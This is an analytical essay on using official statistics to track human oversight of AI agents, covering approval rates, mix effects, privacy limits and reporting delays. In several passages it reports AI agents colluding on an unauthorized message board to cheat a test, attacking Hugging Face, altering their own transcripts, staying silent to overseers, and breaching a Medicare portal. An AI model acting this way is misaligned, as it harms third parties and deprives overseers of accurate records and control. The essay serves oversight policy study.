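Chan and colleagues designed the metrics for AI research, and they note that many relevant factors lie outside it, such as how well the operators of critical infrastructure can resist cyberattacks. The definitions of demand, capacity and achieved oversight apply just as well to invoices or medical records, but the measurements are harder to transfer.

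An AI company holds the code, the review history and the later bug reports, so it can connect a defect to the review that missed it. In the invoice example, the developer's telemetry may show that someone approved a payment, but the customer's accountant discovers months later that the money went to the wrong supplier. Nobody can calculate how many defects reviewers miss unless someone combines these records.

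Permission lists are easier to obtain, since many products document their default settings, but users can change those defaults. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Statistical offices could add questions about high-stakes decisions to the questionnaires they already send to businesses, but firms may then have legal as well as reputational reasons to understate what their agents decide.

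A single national figure for the gap would mean little, because a missed check on a hospital prescription and a missed check on a hotel booking have no common unit. The framework would work better one activity at a time, starting where a rule already defines the demand for checks. If banks must obtain a second signature on transfers above a certain sum, the gap is the number of such transfers that nobody else signed, plus those that someone signed without looking. The unsigned transfers are easy to count, but counting the others requires knowing whether the signer paid attention.

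### What more auto-approval means

Auto-approval appears most clearly in logs, and it has been growing. The share of Claude Code users with auto-approval rules was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. The growth could mean that agents have earned trust, that people have moved to other forms of oversight, or that they have stopped paying attention.

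The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives some support to each explanation. Of its respondents, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation, and 82.2% were more willing to grant it in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Where the agent is more reliable or better contained, demand for oversight has fallen, so less approval need not widen the gap. But people can also trust a tool more than the evidence justifies. One interviewee trusted the tool but added that this didn't mean it did what it claimed.

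Casper and Mindermann favor the explanation that oversight has changed form, citing Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve more often but also interrupt more often. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight among developers: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. A count of approvals misses much of this. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked, 52.3% checked the result at the end and 50.5% set limits in advance. Only 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. However, 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring, which is harder to describe as a new form of oversight.

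Users accept 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people approve permission requests by reflex. But attentive users could produce the same contrast, because most requests are for safe, routine commands, while a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste. An approval rate can't show whether users are paying attention without an independent measure of how many requests they should have refused.

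In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) decided in advance which actions went beyond the task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Every action that went ahead had a person's approval, so the human involvement share for this group would be 100%.

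Other participants first set rules for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and mostly chose "ask". They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. If approval fatigue depended only on the number of requests, they should have been more careful. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, though the study didn't test this. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

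The 40% isn't an error rate either, because Yan distinguishes what the task required from what a person wanted, and some participants may have wanted the extra help. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain as help they wanted.

Further measurements could distinguish between these explanations. If agents have earned trust, defects in unreviewed work should stay rare. If people have moved to monitoring, interruptions or later corrections should rise as approvals fall. If people have stopped paying attention, they will spend no longer on complex requests than on simple ones and miss more errors planted as a test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking review time, how often people disagree with the agent and how many planted errors they catch. They also warn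 that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

Without such tests, the second premise of the early-warning argument is weak. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "oversight saturation" as the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and notes that it can begin unnoticed long before any failure. The number of approvals may stay steady throughout. Planting errors in the work people review would reveal the problem sooner, but the firms whose staff are being tested would have to cooperate.

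### Whether anyone would act on a warning

Anthropic made auto mode the default because it concluded from its own figures that manual approval was giving little protection. In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

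The comparison of real sessions is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. It also included only flagged sessions, so its percentages aren't rates for all use. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. But if its results hold up, the change narrowed the oversight gap for dangerous commands while sharply reducing the number of human approvals. Official statistics on approvals would have shown this as a collapse in oversight.

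A government would have less information than Anthropic and would have to decide how much to trust each alarm. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a statistical office publishes figures for 50 industries every quarter and raises an alarm whenever supervision in one of them drops sharply. Serious failures follow 5% of quarters. The alarm sounds before 80% of those failures, but it also sounds in 10% of the quarters that no failure follows. Over five years there are 1,000 industry-quarters:

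| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure follows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No failure follows | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real. The alarm catches four failures in five, but most of its warnings are false because quiet quarters are so much more common than bad ones. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common failures are. It would be about 7% if failures followed only 1% of quarters, and 67% if they followed 20%.

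An alarm with these properties is still informative, because the probability of a failure rises from 5% to 30% when it sounds and falls to about 1% when it doesn't. That would justify asking firms in the industry for their records, since the regulator would make between three and four inquiries for each real problem it found. The alarm would be a poor basis for requiring human signatures across the industry.

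Requiring two indicators to agree would reduce the false alarms. If a second indicator had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 77% of joint alarms would be real, although the pair would catch only 32 of the 50 failures. The errors are unlikely to be independent if both indicators come from the same provider's telemetry, because a new default setting or classifier could move both at once and cause both to give a false alarm.

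Nobody knows the real values yet, and the most important one, the detection rate, would take longest to learn. With 200 industry-quarters a year, the office would have about 190 without a failure, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reasonably well, but only about ten with one. If the alarm had sounded before eight of those ten failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

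## What totals and averages hide

An alarm for falling supervision could go off even if nobody had become less careful. The human involvement share is an average over many kinds of work, so it changes when one kind grows faster than another, even if involvement within each kind stays the same (a mix effect).

### How a change in the mix misleads

Suppose coding agents make half of all tool calls, with a person involved in 60% of them, and other agents make the rest, with a person involved in 90%. The overall share of calls involving a person is 75%. If coding agents grow to 80% of calls, that share falls to 66%, even though the rate for each group has not changed. A change in the mix can also keep the average stable while supervision declines within groups, which is more dangerous.

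| Situation | Coding's share of calls | Involvement in coding | Involvement elsewhere | Overall involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Coding grows | 80% | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| Coding shrinks and everyone supervises less | 20% | 55% | 80% | 75% |

In the last row, people supervise less in both groups, but the total stays the same because more of the work is now in the group they watch more closely. Something like this could happen, since software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's February sample and Anthropic expects agents to spread to other fields.

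A statistical office that knows each group's size and involvement share can separate the two effects. Let *s* be a group's share of calls and *r* its involvement share, with 0 and 1 marking the two years. The change in the overall share *R* is:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (s₁ − s₀) r₀ + Σ s₁ (r₁ − r₀)

The first sum is the mix effect and the second is the change in supervision within groups. When coding grows, the mix effect is −9 points and the change within groups is 0. In the last row they are +9 and −9, so they cancel. The office could also hold the first year's mix constant, as some price indexes do with a basket of goods. The last row would then show 67.5%, a fall of 7.5 points instead of 9. Either fall would alert a regulator, but the office should choose its method before it sees the results.

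A fall in the share of supervised calls can still matter when it comes entirely from a change in the mix of calls, even though it isn't evidence that anyone has become careless. When coding grows to 80% of calls, unsupervised calls rise from 25% to 34% of the total, and an insurer or regulator would want to know that when estimating how many mistakes could go uncaught.

The mix can also change for purely technical reasons. If a new model let coding agents do the same jobs with half as many calls, coding would fall from half of the total to a third, and the overall involvement share would rise from 75% to 80% without any extra supervision.

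Real usage data has the same problem. Anthropic says it would expect a stable median turn length in Claude Code while many inexperienced users, who give the agent less freedom, are joining. An influx of new users could also distort the overall auto-approve rate. Suppose new users turn on auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, roughly as Anthropic found. If new users' share of sessions rises from half to three-quarters, the overall rate falls from 30% to 25%, even if each person uses auto-approve more as they gain experience.

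Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that use of the Claude.ai chat product had spread across more tasks since November 2025, and that the average conversation had shifted slightly as a result. In another edition, it found that people worked collaboratively with Claude in just over half of Claude.ai conversations, while use through customers' programs was mostly automated. A figure combining the two would show less collaboration if use through programs grew faster than chat use, even if the share of collaboration within each stayed the same.

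Analysts can correct for differences in the mix of tasks behind an average. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, so a simple comparison of countries would partly measure how much coding each one does. After controlling for each country's mix of tasks, Anthropic still found that people in countries with lower adoption were more likely to delegate complete tasks. But the correction works only for categories the analyst has defined. If coding agents move from fixing typos to changing live banking software, an analyst with a single category for coding won't see the change.

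### The July 2026 incident

Some events are too rare to move an average. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on the test.

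The counts are approximate. METR says that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that its investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

Suppose agents across society make a billion tool calls a quarter, and each message or file counts as one call. The 70,000 messages and files would be 0.007% of the total. If all of them were unsupervised, they would lower a human involvement share of 73% by about 0.005 percentage points. A random sample of a million calls, about the size of Anthropic's, would contain roughly 70 of them.

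An aggregation minimum would probably remove even those 70 from any detailed breakdown. They all came from one organization, so a rule that requires 20 customers in each published group would exclude them however many calls there were. This exclusion is deliberate because it protects customers such as a hospital whose agents do unusual work, but it also hides a company whose agents are attacking someone.

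Collecting more data can reveal activities hidden by a minimum number of calls, but not those hidden by a minimum number of customers. If an analyst samples one call in a thousand, a minimum of 50 sampled calls hides activities with fewer than about 50,000 calls in the full logs. Analyzing every call would lower that threshold to 50. But the customer minimum would still exclude an activity that only one company carries out, however many of its calls were analyzed.

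Stronger privacy protection makes small groups harder to follow over time. The method in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) adds random noise to the size of each cluster of records and releases nothing about a cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold, which was 50 in runs on 2,000 records. A parameter called epsilon controls the noise, and smaller values mean more noise and more privacy. With an illustrative epsilon of 0.1, a cluster of 60 records would disappear about 17% of the time, and one of 40 would appear about 19% of the time. A small group of agents could therefore appear and disappear in a quarterly series even if its activity had not changed.

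The total might have left out the July agents anyway, because they were running in an internal evaluation and a statistic on deployed agents may not count those. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied its production safeguards to that evaluation or run its monitors of agents' written reasoning on it. A figure restricted to deployment would leave out agents that had fewer protections than the ones it included.

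Adding tests to the same total would make the count of risky actions rise whenever companies did more safety testing. Anthropic's customer figures already mix tests with other activity. A separate figure for developers' internal agents, including those under test, would be better. Anthropic's September measurements of its own agents are a partial precedent.

### What finer figures would cost

Supporters of public statistics can reply that nobody has to rely on a single average. An office could break down its figures on involvement by stakes, such as whether an action could injure someone or move a large sum of money. This would be more useful than a breakdown by sector, because sectors are a poor guide to what could go wrong. One of Anthropic's clusters, made up of agents that move containers of metallic sodium in laboratories, scored an average of 4.8 out of 10 for risk. A figure for scientific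 research would combine those agents with others that only search the literature.

OpenAI's investigation shows why the choice of breakdown matters. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that used unusually large amounts of reasoning were also the main participants. Breaking the test results down by industry would have shown nothing, but breaking them down by whether a task had ever been solved would have identified the agents most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI established this connection only after the incident.

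Each additional breakdown weakens privacy. Suppose an office publishes the total for a sector and for four of its five regions, but withholds the fifth because it has only one customer. Anyone can subtract the four regional figures from the total to find that customer's figure, so the office has to withhold a second region.

Written descriptions are a greater privacy risk than percentages. In *CLIOPATRA*, researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's grouping tool, and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic patient chats, knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic reports that outside testers could not reidentify any users of its real system. The researchers reply that those tests did not consider an attacker who inserts conversations into the data. An office could avoid much of this risk by publishing only numbers in fixed categories, but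 it would then learn less about new uses of agents.

Companies that deploy agents would do much of the reporting, because they often know the stakes when the model developer doesn't. Many of them can't yet supply the data. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

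A survey by Salt Security suggests that the problem is worse. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点*, only 12.5% of organizations could trace all their agents from the first instruction to the final result. Over 60% needed hours or days of manual work to find out what a particular agent had done the day before. If that took four hours per agent, a firm with seven agents would spend 28 hours reconstructing one day of their activity. Salt Security sells products for this problem, so it benefits from making the problem look large.

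Some firms' records are wrong as well as incomplete. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes a finding by Nudge Security, another vendor, that agents often run on the account of the employee who created them. The logs then show the employee, so a firm may count an agent's unsupervised actions as human work. Its total for agents would be too low, and its human involvement share would be too high if the missing actions were mostly unsupervised. Breaking the data down by sector or stakes wouldn't correct these errors.

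Percentiles take less work for developers, who can calculate them from telemetry they already have. A mean or median would not have shown the growth in Claude Code's longest turns. But a percentile can also change just because the mix of users changes. Suppose 1,000 of a million turns last over 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers then add another million short turns, the percentile falls even though the same people run the agent for just as long. An office should therefore also publish the number of turns over a fixed length, such as 45 minutes, which would stay at 1,000 in this example. Protecting privacy still requires checking that the longest turns don't all come from one or two customers.

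High-risk actions that nobody supervises need their own count because it can't be worked out from the headline figures. Anthropic classified about 8,000 calls in its sample as irreversible and about 270,000 as having no human involvement. These totals would be the same whether a person was involved in every irreversible call or in none of them. Anthropic also plotted clusters of actions by average risk and autonomy and found a few that were high on both, but these averages don't show how many individual actions were.

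If a million of the billion calls in a quarter were high-risk and unsupervised, the 70,000 from the July incident would be 7% of them, which is large enough to notice. But if a classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of all other calls, it would add about ten million false cases, and the incident would shrink to 0.6% of the count. This also assumes that the classifier would recognize the 70,000 messages and files as high-risk. Rules based on recorded facts, such as the size of a payment or whether a deletion was permanent, would produce fewer false cases, though firms would have to label their tools accordingly. A single national count would reveal little about individual firms.

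These figures can show a trend only if their definitions stay fixed. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic introduced a new classifier, sampled more data and published finer breakdowns. These are improvements, but each can make figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

Product changes can break a series too. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. An office that counted human approvals would have to keep that series and publish a second one that counted actions reviewed by either a person or software.

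When a definition has to change, the office can apply the old and new versions to the same sample. If the old classifier gives 70% and the new one gives 66%, four percentage points of the apparent fall come from the change of method. Using both versions roughly doubles the labeling work for that edition. Recalculating earlier years would require keeping old logs for longer, which increases the privacy risk.

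### Events that no aggregate would show

Some harmful events consist of actions that look ordinary one at a time. Writing a file or reading a message is routine for an agent, but in July the trouble came from hundreds of agents doing these things together. Percentages calculated from individual calls would not show that the agents were cooperating.

Statistics also depend on accurate logs. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although the changes were small. An analyst who counted actions from those records would count some that never happened and miss others. None of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI to the problem, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

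Lists of incidents fill part of the gap, but they lack detail. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, compiled 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. If agents made a billion calls a quarter, an illustrative figure, 59 incidents over those five quarters would be about one publicly reported incident for every 85 million calls. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because the list leaves out incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

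METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents individually. According to The Decoder, METR says they would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. They would also need to search training data for similar behavior, which would produce a new statistic. OpenAI has already done a similar search internally. After the incident, it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents became more common as the run went on. That trend might have served as an early warning, but by then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to detect such behavior.

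## The delay between events, figures and decisions

Published figures describe past activity, and critics object that AI agents change too fast for old figures to be a sound basis for policy.

The delay has four parts. Detection is the time until somebody recognizes what happened. A developer's systems log a tool call at once, but an accident may go unnoticed for weeks. Compilation includes waiting for the reporting period to end, collecting companies' records, labeling them and removing groups that are too small to report. Publication adds final checks and the wait for a release date. Decision is the time a government takes to act.

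Suppose a statistical office publishes its figures for January to March on June 30. On average the activity took place in mid-February, so the figures are 4.5 months old when they appear. They remain the latest available until the end of September, when they are 7.5 months old. If activity doubles every *d* months, then over *a* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(a/d)

With a doubling time of four months, activity has grown 2.2 times by June 30 and 3.7 times by the end of September.

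### How fast agent use is growing

The four-month figure comes from recent estimates of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to complete longer tasks. Those estimates measure capability, not usage. Usage data covers particular products and suggests faster growth.

On March 4, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 1.6 million weekly users. By June 2, 90 days later, the number had tripled to more than 5 million, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex usage data, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, which means it doubled about every two and a half months. At that rate, by the time the quarterly figure was published, use would be 3.5 times the level it reported, and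 by the time the next one came out, 8 times that level.

One product's growth may exaggerate the growth of agents in general, because some of its users probably came from rival agents. But user counts don't measure how much each person uses the product. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median use of Codex inside the company in June 2026 was 13 times its November 2025 level in the legal department and 56 times in research. Employees of an AI company are not typical users, though.

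The delay matters more for totals than for shares. A human involvement share of 73% cannot double. If it falls to 65% over a year, as in the invoice example, a figure that is 7.5 months old will be wrong by about five percentage points. But some shares change quickly. Vaughan (2026) reports that in May, 25.6% of individual Codex users submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. That share had risen nearly tenfold from about 3% at the start of the year.

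Old totals also distort incident rates. If a regulator divides this month's incidents by activity from 7.5 months ago, and activity doubles every four months, the rate will look 3.7 times too high. Dividing each quarter's incidents by the same quarter's activity would avoid the error, but the regulator would have to wait for the activity figure.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take to detect an event and decide how to respond. On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions as part of its training and evaluation. It had trouble finding the numbers, so it found a way to run commands on the server behind a public statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, and opened non-public files there. Investigators have found no evidence that it saw anyone's medical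 records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia reports the email to the national cyber agency | 89 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 98 |
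| November 10 | The government announces its response to a review of the breach | 145 |

The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) both give the dates June 18 and September 10. The Straits Times article also reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August. The August 12 date comes from documents released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. The timeline puts the breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States, so the government waited about 83 days rather than 84.

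OpenAI found the breach because it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Australian government systems had also failed to detect it, and Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why, according to Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, detection would now take far less than 55 days, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

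A quarterly statistic on the schedule above would not have helped. On the day of the breach, the newest figures would have covered October to December 2025. The figures for April to June would have appeared on September 30, six days after Albanese's announcement. Figures limited to deployed agents would have omitted both the breach and the Hugging Face incident.

Slow detection also makes recent periods look safer than they were. A count of second-quarter incidents compiled in July would have missed the Medicare breach because nobody knew about it yet. Suppose there are 40 incidents every quarter, and companies have found only half of them when the office makes its first count. The newest quarter will show 20 incidents and older, revised quarters will show 40, so safety will always seem to have just improved. The office can avoid this by comparing first counts only with other first counts.

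First reports can also get details wrong. In an email on September 10, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). In a later statement, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

### Which indicators move first

A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes only after it. For harm caused by agents, the usual order of indicators, from earliest to latest, is capability tests, permissions, activity, near misses and harm itself.

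Researchers might first find in a laboratory test that a model can process a batch of invoices without help. Firms then connect agents to their bank accounts and let them pay small sums without approval. The number of payments in the logs rises. A bank blocks an agent's payment to a fake supplier. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Later, another agent pays a fake supplier and nobody can recover the money.

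Activity lags behind capability because firms need time to choose agents, connect them to other software and give them permissions, and because someone has to build the tools. The number of public tools in Stein's collection grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to roughly 177,000.

Activity figures can still give a warning before harm when the harm depends on volume or takes a long time to surface. If agents make one serious mistake in every 10,000 payments, a group of firms whose agents make 1,000 payments a month should expect about one mistake every ten months. At 100,000 payments a month, they should expect ten mistakes a month. The payment count would show the expansion immediately, while accountants might not find the mistakes until the end of the year. The same applies to hiring agents, whose biases may take years to become apparent.

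Activity figures give little or no warning of harm that an agent can do at its first opportunity. Criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers may not appear in the figures at all. An agent can also cause harm during testing, before its developer releases it, as happened in the Medicare case. That agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal. The failed attempt was a near miss, but it happened too late for a monthly count to help.

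The more useful early indicator was that OpenAI had given an internal model live internet access without the full set of safeguards in its public products. The company has since blocked live access in these research environments and serves web pages from stored copies instead. A list of permissions would have recorded this access before June 18, though someone would still have had to recognize the danger.

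### Faster figures, near misses and baselines

Supporters can reply that much of the delay is avoidable. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' AI models, automatically records whether a model ended each response by calling an external tool. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses these records to calculate weekly growth in agents' use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds in OpenRouter data that agents' token use grew faster than other use between January 2024 and April 2026. Codex data can also come out quickly. On June 26, Vaughan wrote about figures for the week that ended on June 11.

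An office that received automatic reports could therefore plausibly publish each month's figures two weeks after the month ended. The activity they covered would be one month old on average when they appeared, and two months old when the next figures replaced them. Even if activity doubled every two and a half months, it would have grown to only 1.3 times its earlier level when the figures appeared and 1.7 times when they were replaced, compared with 3.5 and 8 times under the quarterly schedule.

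Monthly reporting works better for activity than for supervision. OpenRouter's record that a model called a tool doesn't show whether anyone approved the call, so the office would still need a classifier to estimate the human involvement share. Monthly figures also cover fewer customers than quarterly ones. If 24 customers in an industry use agents over a quarter but only 15 in a typical month, a minimum of 20 customers would allow the quarterly figure but not the monthly one. The office could publish activity monthly and supervision quarterly.

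Counting near misses would show a change in risk sooner than counting harm because near misses are more common. Suppose agents cause one harmful payment and 25 blocked payments in a typical quarter, and then become twice as likely to make mistakes. Blocked payments would rise to about 50, far outside the usual variation of about five either way. Harmful payments would rise from one to two, but two or more would occur in about 26% of quarters even if nothing had changed. Near misses are a reliable guide to harm only if both have the same causes and banks keep checking payments in the same way. A bank that installed better fraud detection, for example, would block more payments even if agents made no more mistakes.

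Even a late figure is useful as a baseline. If a government begins to require human signatures on large payments in January, it needs the previous year's figures to judge whether the rule changed anything, and a delay of some months in publishing them matters little. Policymakers can also adjust a late figure for growth since it was measured. If the published total is one billion tool calls and is 4.5 months old, a doubling time between 2.5 and 4 months would put the current total between 2.2 and 3.5 billion. That range is wide, but it is better than treating one billion as current. The correction fails when growth changes abruptly. Codex's weekly users more than tripled in about a month after OpenAI released a new model in February, and an estimate based on January's growth would probably have missed most of that increase.

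The value of faster figures also depends on how quickly governments can act on them. If lawmakers take a year to pass a law, reducing the age of the figures from 4.5 months to one month shortens the whole process from 16.5 months to 13. A regulator that can ask a bank for its records the same week gains proportionally much more. Some events happen too fast for either to respond in time. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

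### When notification works better

Incident notification works better than statistics when a particular organization can limit the damage. Services Australia's staff needed to know that its server had a flaw so that they could fix it, and they could not have identified the server from a national figure. Notification also works better for a leaked password or a mistaken payment that a bank could still recall.

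OpenAI had no legal duty to report the Medicare breach. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that on November 10 the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its review, including a requirement that AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behavior. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The review also recommended a time limit for reporting, but the government has not said how long it will be. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

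A reporting deadline would remove only part of the delay, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the time it documented the breach, the government would have heard by August 15 instead of September 10, which would have cut the wait from 84 days to 58. Removing the 55 days before OpenAI documented the breach would have required better monitoring.

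A notification also has no effect until someone reads it. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, a few days before the company sent it.

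Regulators would still need activity figures to calculate incident rates from notifications. Companies newly subject to a reporting law would probably report more incidents even if their agents behaved as before, so the first year's count would be a poor baseline.

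## Use in labor policy

Labor officials would use activity figures as a forecast, whereas safety regulators would use them as the denominator of an incident rate. Employment statistics record job losses and falls in vacancies only after they happen. If AI use rose before those changes, a government could expand retraining before employers stopped hiring, budget for more unemployment claims, and prepare the regions that depend on the affected industries. This approach works only if AI activity leads to changes in employment and the figures give some idea of which workers will lose out.

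### A Generative AI Intensity Index

The most developed plan for such a forecast is the Generative AI Intensity Index in *Counting AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings. Brookings credits the idea to SeedAI, a policy group. The index would cover all use of generative AI, not just agents.

Large AI providers already meter the tokens or queries their models process. The next step is to convert these counts into Normalized Token Equivalents, a common unit that would let an analyst add text from one company's model to images from another's. Providers would then match the usage to each customer's industry code and location, remove identifying details and report totals by industry and region, so firms that use AI would have no new forms to fill in. Statisticians would combine the totals with quarterly surveys of workers to produce an index and update it as new data arrived, much as the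 Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta does with GDPNow, its running estimate of economic growth.

Brookings suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, could set the technical rules, which would include how many tokens an image counts as. A design firm that generates 100,000 images a month would use 100 million units if one image equals 1,000 tokens, and a billion if it equals 10,000. Neither rate is obviously right, since NIST could base the conversion on computing power or on price, and the choice could determine whether design or law appeared to use more AI.

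Matching usage to industries is also difficult. If a software company buys access to a model and uses it to answer the phones at 500 dental practices, the provider's customer is the software company, so the tokens would probably count as software rather than health care.

Brookings says the index could be an "early warning system for labor transitions". A surge in AI use in legal services or graphic design might be a sign that demand for lawyers or designers is about to change, and the government could expand retraining in the affected regions. Local workforce boards, which run job training, might help writers learn to use AI tools or move to tasks that AI can't do.

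Regional planners would use the index to forecast demand for electricity, water and network capacity. The case for this use looks weaker, because a provider can process a request far from the customer. A law firm in Ohio may rely on a data center in Virginia, and Brookings itself notes that one company's AI system might run on servers in several countries.

The index would provide almost no information about unsupervised work, because the number of tokens depends mainly on how much text a model reads and writes, whether or not anyone checks the result.

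| Users | Jobs AI does each month | Tokens per job | Total tokens | Jobs nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms, first year | 1,000 contract reviews | 50,000 | 50 million | 0 |
| Law firms, second year, with an agent that rereads the whole file | 1,000 contract reviews | 250,000 | 250 million | 0 |
| Support centers, both years | 10,000 refunds | 2,000 | 20 million | 8,000 |

All the unsupervised work is in the support centers, which use the fewest tokens. If a state divided a $10 million retraining fund between the two industries in proportion to token use, legal staff would get $7.1 million in the first year and $9.3 million in the second, even though only the software had changed.

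The index does not measure oversight. This limits its use but is not a mistake, since Brookings did not design it for that purpose. Providers could also report how many tool calls a person approved, but the index would then need a classifier, which would introduce labeling errors.

### What existing surveys count

The Census Bureau already asks a national sample of firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it publishes every two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was about 22% in July.

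Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whether they count firms, employees or individual users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption around the end of 2025 at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of individuals give higher figures still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Even if every employee of an adopting firm used AI, only 32% of employees would be users. Unless the surveys reached different kinds of people, some of the 41% must work for firms that report no AI use.

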